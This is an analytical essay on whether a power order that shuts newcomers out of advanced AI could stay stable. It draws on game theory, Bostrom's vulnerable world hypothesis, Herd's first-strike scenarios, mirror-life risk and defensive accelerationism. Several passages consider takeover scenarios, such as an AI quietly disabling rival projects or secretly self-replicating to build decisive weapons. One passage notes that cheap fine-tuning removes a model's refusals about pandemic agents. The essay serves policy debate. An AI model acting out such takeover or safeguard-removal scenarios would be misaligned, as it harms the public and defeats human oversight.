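# Whether a power structure closed to newcomers could stay stable after advanced AI

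## What a defensive equilibrium after advanced AI would be

A defensive equilibrium is a settlement in which those who hold power use advanced AI to block new challengers, and no one able to break the settlement expects to gain by doing so. Incumbents are the states, companies or groups that already hold frontier AI and take part in the settlement. A newcomer is any actor outside it that could gain power by building or obtaining advanced AI. The idea comes up in debates about what political order could follow superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. Some writers think such an order can last only if those who already have superintelligence stop everyone else from building it, and from using it without safeguards. Others think that nobody could enforce those limits, that they are unnecessary, or that the people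 they shut out would fight them.

### Equilibrium and stability

In game theory, an arrangement is an equilibrium when no party can do better by changing its own behaviour while the rest keep to theirs. Take a newcomer that is considering a secret project to build superintelligence. Write C for what it gets by complying, W for what it gets if the project succeeds, L for what it gets if the incumbents catch it, and p for its own estimate of the chance of success. It complies when

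C ≥ pW + (1 − p)L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying (C) is worth 10, success 100 and getting caught (L) −20. The newcomer then complies as long as p, its chance of success, is no higher than one in four. Incumbents can raise C by sharing wealth, lower L by threatening a harsher punishment, or lower p by monitoring and sabotage. If they reduce p to zero, the order no longer depends on whether the newcomer likes the settlement. An order can therefore be stable because newcomers accept it or because they are too weak to challenge it, and most proposals combine the two.

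The textbook condition covers only one deviator at a time, which is too lenient here. Generals, executives and allied governments can act together, so the test has to cover any coalition that could plausibly form. Because p is a belief, an overconfident newcomer can wreck an order that would be stable if p were accurate.

An order in equilibrium is stable only if it can also recover from shocks, such as an employee leaking a frontier model, a ruler dying without an agreed successor, or someone inventing a training method that needs a hundredth of the compute (the specialised chips and processing time that AI runs on). In the example above, an invention that raises p from 0.1 to 0.4 makes the secret project worth 28, compared with 10 for complying. The order then survives only if the incumbents bring p back down before the newcomer finishes.

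In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) doubts that a world of many AI holders would have any equilibrium to return to. He argues that older balances of power worked because no earlier kind of power let its holder create new kinds quickly, whereas powerful AI can produce both better AI and novel weapons. He uses this to argue for concentrating power, but it seems to be a problem for small clubs too, since two incumbents whose systems improve every month would also see their odds against each other change. They would have to slow the improvement or keep renegotiating as fast as the technology changes. Herd also asks people who picture one person controlling the whole future whether they mean a long-term stable outcome or a transition lasting years, decades or centuries. The same question applies to any other arrangement, so anyone who claims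 that a settlement would hold needs to specify for how long.

Whether such an order would last is a separate question from whether it would be good. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a badly run state today may lose ground to competitors, lose its people to emigration or pick up ideas from more successful neighbours. A bad order covering the whole world would face none of these pressures because it would have no neighbours. Herd is far more hopeful. He gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good outcomes if one powerful person gains lasting control of superintelligence, because he thinks secure power would remove the fears and rivalries that have made rulers cruel. He concedes that this is a guess, and it can't be tested against history because no ruler has ever held that kind of power.

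### Who may build, and who may use without filters

Discussions of excluding newcomers often conflate limits on building powerful AI with limits on unfiltered access to it. Unfiltered access means use without the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that restrict what ordinary users can obtain.

Governments can stop others from building advanced AI while still letting them use it with safeguards. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes a scenario in which governments would stop everyone else from training a superintelligence but let the public develop drugs with a superhuman medical AI that cannot comply with requests for bioweapons. Some limits in the current market apply only to use. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to general customers and, with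 fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a verification programme.

Secrecy is one way to limit what others can build. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an incumbent is protecting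 the world or its own lead.

If either limit fails, the other can fail too. A thief who copies a model's trained parameters gets unfiltered use without having built anything, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters for others to run and alter. Unfiltered use of a system that is good at AI research would also give a newcomer much of what it needs to build its own, apart from the compute, so a settlement has to police both building and unfiltered use to stay closed.

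### Enforcers, insiders and outsiders

Whether anyone "able to break" the settlement wants to do so depends on who has that ability. Its enforcers have it, because they run the monitoring, control the data centres and command the force behind the rules. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. Herd expects that power based on superintelligence will mostly not depend on human loyalty. That would reduce the enforcers to whoever instructs the AI. If so, soldiers and police could no longer break the settlement by refusing orders, but its stability would depend heavily on whether the AI obeys.

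Engineers, shareholders, legislators and the governments of junior allies form a larger circle of insiders who benefit from the order but don't control its enforcement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a small example from Jasmine Sun's reporting in the *New York Times*. Some Anthropic employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better frontier models even without a guarantee that competitors would do the same, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, shut the suggestion down. Such employees can resign, leak or organise, but they cannot by themselves change what the company builds.

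Everyone else, including excluded states, rival firms and most of the public, is an outsider. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that outsiders might fare tolerably, because altruists among the decision-makers could threaten retaliation if their colleagues moved against the rest of humanity. The altruists would need to control weapons themselves, which would make them enforcers. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that ordinary people gained political weight when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. On that view, people who can threaten no one get no say. The commenter's history is very compressed, but it shows that outsiders may stay quiet either because the order serves them or because they cannot hurt it. A leaked weapon is more dangerous to the order if outsiders are quiet only because they cannot hurt it.

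### Four arrangements

The most concentrated possibility is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own position and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. For example, a laboratory might gain a decisive lead, and its AI might then quietly disable every rival project while daily life went on much as before. Bostrom allows for something similar, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable day to day. His concept is broader than dictatorship, since a democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone has reason to enforce on everyone else.

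A few states might instead hold power. Washington and Beijing, for example, could nationalise their leading laboratories, take over the AI supply chain and block any future system that conflicts with their joint terms. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* treats roughly this as the default path and compares it with the superpowers' shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Herd generally expects the leaders of an AI race to sabotage everyone else, but finds this one near-peer case fairly plausible because nuclear deterrence could restrain sabotage. Each incumbent would have to watch the other as well as the newcomers. American strategists have not settled on such a duopoly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence.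 One of the paper's recommendations is technology for verifying potential agreements, which a duopoly would probably need.

Licensed builders selling filtered access would look more like a regulated industry. An authority would allow perhaps half a dozen companies to train powerful models if they passed safety tests. A hospital could rent a highly capable AI research assistant that refuses to help design a pathogen, while a laboratory without a licence could not get chips. Parts of this were under discussion in late 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past successive capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company framed these as shared industry standards, and it wants a market in which "many companies can succeed", as quoted in People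 Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. California's proposals are closer to state control. A report commissioned by the governor, described by Hashim and colleagues, calls for state authority to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

The last arrangement is open access with strong defences. Anyone may build or run a powerful model, and society relies on making attacks fail. Cities test wastewater for new pathogens, DNA suppliers screen their orders, and AI finds and patches software flaws before criminals can use them. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* expresses the general hope that broadly distributed power is safer because more of the world can help build a "resilience ecosystem". But OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved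 security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Because this arrangement shuts nobody out, it is not a defensive equilibrium in the sense used here, but anyone arguing for exclusion has to show that it would fail.

### Who holds the frontier in late 2026

A few American companies hold most of the leading AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. PYMNTS reported that it passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a day after the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. TecAdmin notes that all of these models are closed, meaning customers can use them through an online interface but cannot download them. In *AI #197*, from early December, the newsletter writer Zvi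 Mowshowitz takes for granted that closed American models have a large lead in capability. Open-weight releases have continued, however. Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in November.

Public rankings probably understate how capable incumbents' best models are. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the test scores METR examined covered three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen at the time.

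Anthropic's capability scores are the main reason the question of a post-superintelligence order no longer looks remote. Since October 2025, its models' scores on the company's own capability index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its best guess, Rodriguez reports, was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

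It is much less clear how far this is from superintelligence. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In an interview quoted by Hashim and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. However, human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. The company reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says "We are not there yet". The redactions also leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure, and benchmark scores are a weak guide to strategic ability. A one-year forecast seems fragile on this evidence,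 but it is still strong enough that someone designing a settlement should not assume there will be decades to prepare.

The same acceleration could strengthen a closed order if the methods stay secret, because the leader extends its lead and a newcomer's chance of success falls. But a leak would give the newcomer the same boost, which could break the order.

### What a judge of such a settlement must answer

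The questions below build on one another. For example, someone who finds that exclusion is unnecessary has much less reason to ask how to enforce it.

1. Does stability require shutting newcomers out at all? Much of the case that it does comes from the vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some technologies would by default let small groups devastate civilisation.
2. Could defence and deterrence protect a world in which many actors hold powerful AI?
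3. If not, can incumbents actually stop others from building it?
4. Can they limit unfiltered use of the systems that exist, for instance by releasing models in tiers to different classes of user?
5. Would rival states and excluded states accept the limits, or could the incumbents do without their acceptance?
6. Would elites, companies and the public inside the incumbent countries go along?
7. How long could the order last, and could it harden into lock-in, where institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time?

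## Whether stability requires shutting newcomers out

People who want to keep newcomers out are mostly worried about weapons. Their argument, pieced together from several writers, has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will let its holders make at least one weapon that is cheap, enormously destructive and close to impossible to defend against.
2. If enough actors can make that weapon, one of them will use it, deliberately or by accident.
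3. Threats of punishment will not stop all of them.
4. Keeping the AI from most actors is easier than letting them have it and then keeping them from the weapon.

If all four are true, a world open to newcomers eventually ends in disaster. If any is false, the argument fails as stated, although a weaker version may still hold.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The usual starting point is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

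Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered, in the 1930s, that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. A ban on physics research would have led expelled students to guess at the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, and people live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance.

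The hypothesis generalises from this example. It is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis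 is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

A weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make than one built from glass and a battery. Bostrom considers a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If such a team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

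Bostrom offers two general remedies. The first is preventive policing, which would let a state intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no threat would deter. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, AI monitors the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The second is global governance, which is needed because a single state that refused to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that kills billions. He acknowledges that both remedies could entrench despots or leave the world with a single point of failure, and he does not judge whether they would be worth it overall.

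Neither remedy requires limiting who may hold advanced AI. In principle, everyone could keep a powerful system while the police watched what they did with it. Bostrom's argument supports exclusion only if it is easier to watch the builders of AI than to watch every laboratory and garage. That seems true as long as training a powerful model takes an enormous data centre, which is much harder to hide than a biology bench. It would stop being true if building became cheap, because enforcing exclusion would then require much the same surveillance as the Panopticon. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that computing and manufacturing sites will get smaller and more scattered, and that finding dangerous projects will take closer and closer monitoring of each one.

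Excluding newcomers also wouldn't remove the danger Bostrom calls "safe first strike". He imagines a Cold War in which each superpower could track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever struck first would suffer relatively little damage, or at least expect to, so either might attack out of fear alone. He lists AI among the technologies that could create such a situation. The danger requires only two incumbents, so a Washington–Beijing duopoly would face it even without newcomers.

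### A first-strike game with a growing number of players

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) assumes that AI reliably follows its holder's orders and asks what happens as more people get systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Any of them could tell their AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, make itself smarter and keep inventing weapons until it found one that would win. If hiding in ordinary factories were too risky, the AI could go underground or away from Earth. Herd thinks the first person to do this probably wins. He also thinks that person is likely to be among the worst holders, because ruthless people don't share decent people's hesitation to risk mass destruction.

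Herd likens the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. When the same players meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation in later rounds can keep them peaceful. Herd's game has no later rounds because a successful attacker leaves no one able to retaliate.

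Calling this a prisoner's dilemma is a strong claim, since it implies that every holder would attack even if it were certain that all the others were peaceful. Many holders would surely prefer a shared peace to winning a ruinous war. But the growing number of players can cause trouble even then. Give peace an invented value of 10 for each holder. A lone attacker gets 6, an attacker gets 2 if someone else attacks as well, and a holder that waits while another attacks gets 0. Write q for the chance that all the others wait. Waiting is then the better choice as long as

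10q ≥ 6q + 2(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least one third. Two holders who are each 90 per cent sure of the other can relax. With eleven holders, each of whom is 90 per cent sure of each of the other ten, q falls to about 0.35 (assuming the ten decide independently), and peace barely survives. When a twelfth joins, q drops to 0.31. Every holder now does better by attacking, although none of them wants a war.

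So Herd's worry about growing numbers applies even if no one is malicious. But the limit on numbers depends heavily on trust. If each holder were 99 per cent sure of each of the others, the same peace could survive with 110 holders. Verification, communication and a record of good behaviour could therefore provide some of the stability that exclusion is supposed to provide.

The same numbers help explain Herd's 2026 argument that no stable game exists while AI keeps producing new weapons and better AI. If an invention raised the lone attacker's payoff from 6 to 11, the game would become a true prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make waiting the better choice. Another invention might lower the payoff again, but peace would have to hold until then. Herd accepts that mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, might preserve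 stability through a transition, but he doubts it would last once AI can invent new weapons and people can spread into space. Nine states have lived with nuclear weapons so far, and he thinks a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might also be survivable, though not indefinitely.

Two of Herd's footnotes narrow his claim considerably. One limits it to AI that could threaten humanity's existence by taking over, creating superweapons or rapidly building other AI that could do these things. For AI below that threshold, he would prefer broad access, even to models that give some help with engineered bioweapons. In the other, he says he would be undecided between proliferation and concentrated power if "egregious misalignment" were not a concern, meaning AI that turns out to have seriously different aims from those its makers intended. More builders mean more chances to make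 such a system. Much of his case for exclusion therefore depends on the risk that someone will build one by accident. By Herd's own account, someone who is confident that developers will solve that problem has a much weaker reason to keep newcomers out.

### When a newcomer is dangerous

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre tries to state exactly which facts about warfare would make early action against rivals necessary. Tyre argues that the danger requiring such action arises if conflict between powerful AIs is decided by a technology that favours either the attacker or the smarter side, and if someone can develop and deploy that technology cheaply or quietly.

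A technology favours the attacker, or is offence-dominant, when attacking with it costs much less than defending against it. To explain what it means for a technology to favour the smarter side, Tyre imagines two AIs, one smarter than the other, each commanding a fleet of drones. If the less intelligent AI could make up for its worse tactics with a few extra drones, resources matter more than intelligence. If it would need vastly more, even a slightly smarter opponent is very dangerous. Nuclear weapons are strongly offence-dominant but don't meet the cost condition. Uranium is scarce and bombs are difficult to develop, so the international community has been able to keep them to about nine states.

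Tyre thinks AI conflict will probably meet the conditions, because attackers choose where to fight. They need only one front where offence is easy, so a defender has to be safe on all of them. Even if defence has the advantage when the first AI scientists and engineers arrive, Tyre expects the next generation, perhaps a few months later, to open up new technologies that make the balance uncertain again.

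Favouring the attacker and favouring the smarter side have different consequences for newcomers, however. If the smarter side wins, a newcomer with a weaker model loses, and incumbents are safe as long as they stay ahead. Tyre's argument assumes that the leading systems stay close in capability. Where the gap is large, incumbents could let newcomers build modest systems and rely on their own lead for safety. A newcomer that is far behind is dangerous only if some weapon favours the attacker so heavily that even an old model can help it do terrible damage. The case for shutting out weak newcomers therefore depends almost entirely on cheap weapons of this kind.

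One reader told Tyre that such weapons are rare. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it, and German submarines in the First World War had great success against Allied shipping without winning the war. Tyre is unsure what to make of this but offers two replies. The first is that aggressors usually want to take things rather than annihilate their enemies. The second is that history may contain few lopsided wars because they end quickly or never start. The first reply seems right about a group that only wants destruction. It applies less well to a newcomer that wants to rule, because a newcomer hoping to take over a functioning world can't use weapons that would wreck it.

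### Why obedient AI would not remove the danger

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and written about neural networks, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that all this would still matter if developers learned to make AI that does what it should. He thinks what matters is how much destructive power AI confers, whether a person or a machine uses it, and that people on both sides of the debate pay too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. In his view, a superintelligence that understands biology well enough to design cures could also design plagues, because the two kinds of knowledge cannot be separated.

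Nielsen asks what would happen if a doomsday cult had such a system. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific training. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The worry is that AI would supply the competence that apocalyptic groups have mostly lacked.

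Nielsen thinks that building AI systems to refuse dangerous requests is an unstable safeguard once many groups hold the technology. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce pandemic agents. Armed forces and people who object to censoring knowledge would also want versions with fewer limits. In a postscript, Nielsen says that unless one organisation that controls superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance", other parties will build it too and their aims will clash.

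Nielsen doesn't conclude that newcomers should be shut out, and instead favours building up institutions and defences outside the AI companies. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. In 1900, the great powers could cause mayhem but could not endanger the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. He argues that vulnerability also depends on institutions, so the same technology could be survivable in one society and ruinous in another. He expects surveillance to be part of any solution, but he wants systems designed to protect people from those doing the surveillance without relying on a trusted central authority,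 and he concedes that nobody currently knows how to build them.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warns against relying too heavily on governance. But if Nielsen is right that vulnerability comes in degrees, the need to exclude newcomers would too, and some restrictions could make sense even if Hanson is partly right.

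### How the risk grows with the number of holders

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that deterrence on the model of mutually assured destruction breaks down as the number of actors rises. Some simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Let each of N actors have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

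1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each actor independently carries a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the combined yearly risk is about 1 per cent with ten actors and about 63 per cent with a thousand. For a thousand actors to be as safe as ten, each one's yearly risk would have to be about a hundred times lower, or roughly one in 100,000.

Total risk grows with time as it does with the number of actors. Ten actors over a hundred years have as many chances to go wrong as a thousand actors in one year, so their total risk is also 63 per cent. On these assumptions, a small club slows the build-up of risk but doesn't make the world safe. The extra time is valuable if the members use it to lower p.

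The assumption that the risks are independent matters a great deal. They might not be, partly because nobody knows whether a cheap weapon that can't be defended against is possible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is, and that each actor would then have a 1 per cent chance of using it each year. Each actor's average yearly risk is still 0.1 per cent. But the chance that anyone ever uses the weapon can't exceed 10 per cent, however many actors there are and however much time passes, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it is impossible.

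Deterrence changes the result too. If threats removed 90 per cent of each actor's risk, p would fall to 0.01 per cent. The table compares the three cases.

| Number of actors | Independent, 0.1% each | Deterrence removes 90% of the risk | 10% chance that the weapon is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 10% |

*Risk of at least one catastrophe in the first year.*

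Even if deterrence works nine times out of ten, a thousand actors still pose a combined yearly risk of almost one in ten. Deterrence would probably also work less well with so many actors, because it depends on knowing whom to punish, and tracing an engineered virus to one of a thousand laboratories is harder than tracing a missile to one of nine states.

Some people also cannot be deterred. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, far too many if each could destroy a city. He also doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know, to within several powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation.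 Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, that changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Exclusion looks much stronger by this standard, since it could in theory reduce the number of people with access from billions to a few dozen.

But the one-in-a-million figure is for individuals and doesn't apply directly to states or companies. An organisation that can build a frontier model has a great deal to lose and many employees who might object to destroying the world. The third premise, that threats won't stop everyone, is therefore very strong if "newcomers" means everyone with a laptop, but considerably weaker if it means the next five governments.

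The arithmetic supports a limit on the number of actors and some standards for membership, but it doesn't justify barring every newcomer. Going from ten actors to eleven adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk, while going from ten to a thousand adds 62 points. One reckless incumbent with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing disaster is as dangerous as ten ordinary ones, so a group that admitted a careful newcomer and restrained its worst member could be safer than one that stayed closed.

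### Does a cheap weapon with no defence exist?

The case for shutting newcomers out requires only one sufficiently offense-dominant weapon. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* lists mirror life and misaligned superintelligence as plausible candidates.

Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one version of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report, which concludes that even a small initial population could spread widely, and that containment and defence might become impossible after the first successful experiment. *Principles for Communicating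 the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports warnings that infections could outstrip society's ability to develop and deploy countermeasures at scale. If these fears are right, mirror life would be at least about as hard to defend against as any other threat yet described.

No one has made a mirror organism yet, however. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists who raised the alarm in the journal *Science* in December 2024 thought the capability was at least a decade away and would need large investment. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years. Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly reduce the expertise and resources required, which is reasonable but can only be a guess at present.

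The danger is also uncertain. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, though the scientists argued that a robust enough one might thrive anyway. According to a Russian-language news article, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British science advisers have noted that the reversed structure could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test, and nobody should want one, given the harm it might do.

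Mirror life would also be a strange weapon, since it would spread to its maker's own country. The RAND report mentions people who reject the scientific warnings, people who think they can control the risks, and people who assume they could control the organism as a weapon. These people are mistaken, and the other likely makers, who want the apocalypse, are suicidal. Threats of retaliation would have little effect on either group, which supports the claim that deterrence leaves gaps.

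Mirror life seems to offer weaker support for a closed order. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, while leaving useful mirror molecules legal. Under RAND's strategy, the United States would begin by engaging China and other scientific powers. RAND warns that working only within an alliance or bloc could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid, and it considers secrecy infeasible. All these proposals would restrain incumbents as much as newcomers. If they worked, mirror life would give no reason to reserve advanced AI for a few.

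Defenders of exclusion can answer that a ban on one organism covers only a known weapon. Tyre points out that governments would have to predict which weapons the next generation of AI might find, ban them in advance and hope they were all expensive enough for the bans to work. Policing every ingredient of every possible weapon might also be more intrusive than policing AI.

This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend mainly on weapons that nobody has thought of yet, rather than on mirror life, and there is bound to be little evidence about such weapons. Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. He says that none is known today, but in his 2026 essay he thinks it very likely that superintelligence would find one.

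The other candidates have problems too. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, said he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it, and at least two people later worked out plausible home-made designs. But fissile material is still the bottleneck, so even a simple bomb would be expensive. Misaligned superintelligence fits the case for exclusion best, because the ban would apply to the AI itself rather than to a separate weapon. But an incumbent could build it as easily as a newcomer. Keeping newcomers out would reduce the number of attempts but would not make the remaining ones safe.

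We can't rule out a cheap weapon that no one could defend against. But anyone who defends excluding newcomers for this reason should say how likely they think such a weapon is, because the risk that exclusion could remove is no greater than that probability.

### Harming the incumbents and defeating them

A commenter on *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* objects that a handful of people could harm the strongest actors but never defeat them. The commenter argues that bioweapons are slow and that drone swarms can stop other drone swarms, and cannot imagine a weapon that would let a terrorist cell beat an army. The commenter allows one exception, a superintelligence with nanotechnology.

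The case for excluding newcomers depends on whether the aim is to protect the public or to preserve the political order. Bostrom's threshold concerns harm, so a pathogen that killed 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation even if every government survived with its army and its AI intact. Someone who wants to protect the public therefore doesn't need to show that newcomers could win. The claim that the political order would collapse needs further support, because an incumbent with automated factories and well-protected data centres might stay in power through a plague that killed most of its own citizens.

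The ability to do serious harm can still change a power structure, because it gives a newcomer bargaining power. North Korea could not win a war against the United States, but its nuclear weapons make removing its government too dangerous. If a newcomer acquired a comparable threat before the incumbents could stop it, they would find it very hard to expel and might have to accept it as a member.

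The nuclear order is the best available example of a power structure that admitted newcomers, slowly and reluctantly, without falling apart. The American monopoly lasted four years, and there are now nine nuclear states, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Bostrom notes that some scholars attribute this to a good deal of luck.

The comparison is limited because a nuclear bomb cannot design a better bomb. If Herd is right about how quickly AI can produce better AI and new weapons, a newcomer that can only hurt the incumbents this year might be able to defeat them next year. Incumbents with a secure lead could risk admitting a few latecomers, but they would have much more reason to stop newcomers early if that lead could disappear within months.

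## Whether defence and deterrence could make exclusion unnecessary

A world open to newcomers could last if most attacks failed, or if most people able to attack chose not to. The standard is demanding. On the many-actors calculation, a thousand holders of powerful AI are as safe as ten only if each of them is about a hundred times less dangerous. But defence and deterrence can share the work. If nine in ten would-be attackers hold back and nine in ten attacks fail, the risk falls by a factor of a hundred. (This assumes that the attackers nobody can deter are no more skilled than the rest, which may be too generous.)

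### Defence without a central protector

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, aims to protect people without putting a protector in charge of them. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, expands the name as decentralised and democratic differential defensive acceleration. He wants technology to keep advancing, but would favour the kinds that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't give more power to central authorities.

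He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing a new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Open instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. Most people rely on filtered air, and about 60 per cent of them follow simple advice to put on a mask or stay at home when a test finds the virus. The outbreak disappears in two months.

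The story works because an epidemic shrinks once each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others and that filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then cut their chance of passing on the virus by 60 per cent, each case leads to only 0.96 new ones. The measures can work even if each is imperfect and nobody knows who released the virus.

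Buterin also has a political reason for wanting defence to be easy. Where defence is hard, he expects either a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or a permanent protector who takes power by promising safety. He thinks central authority is often a source of danger, and cites the contested possibility that government-funded virus research caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Supporters of exclusion could agree and still say that defence is currently too hard for a decentralised order to survive.

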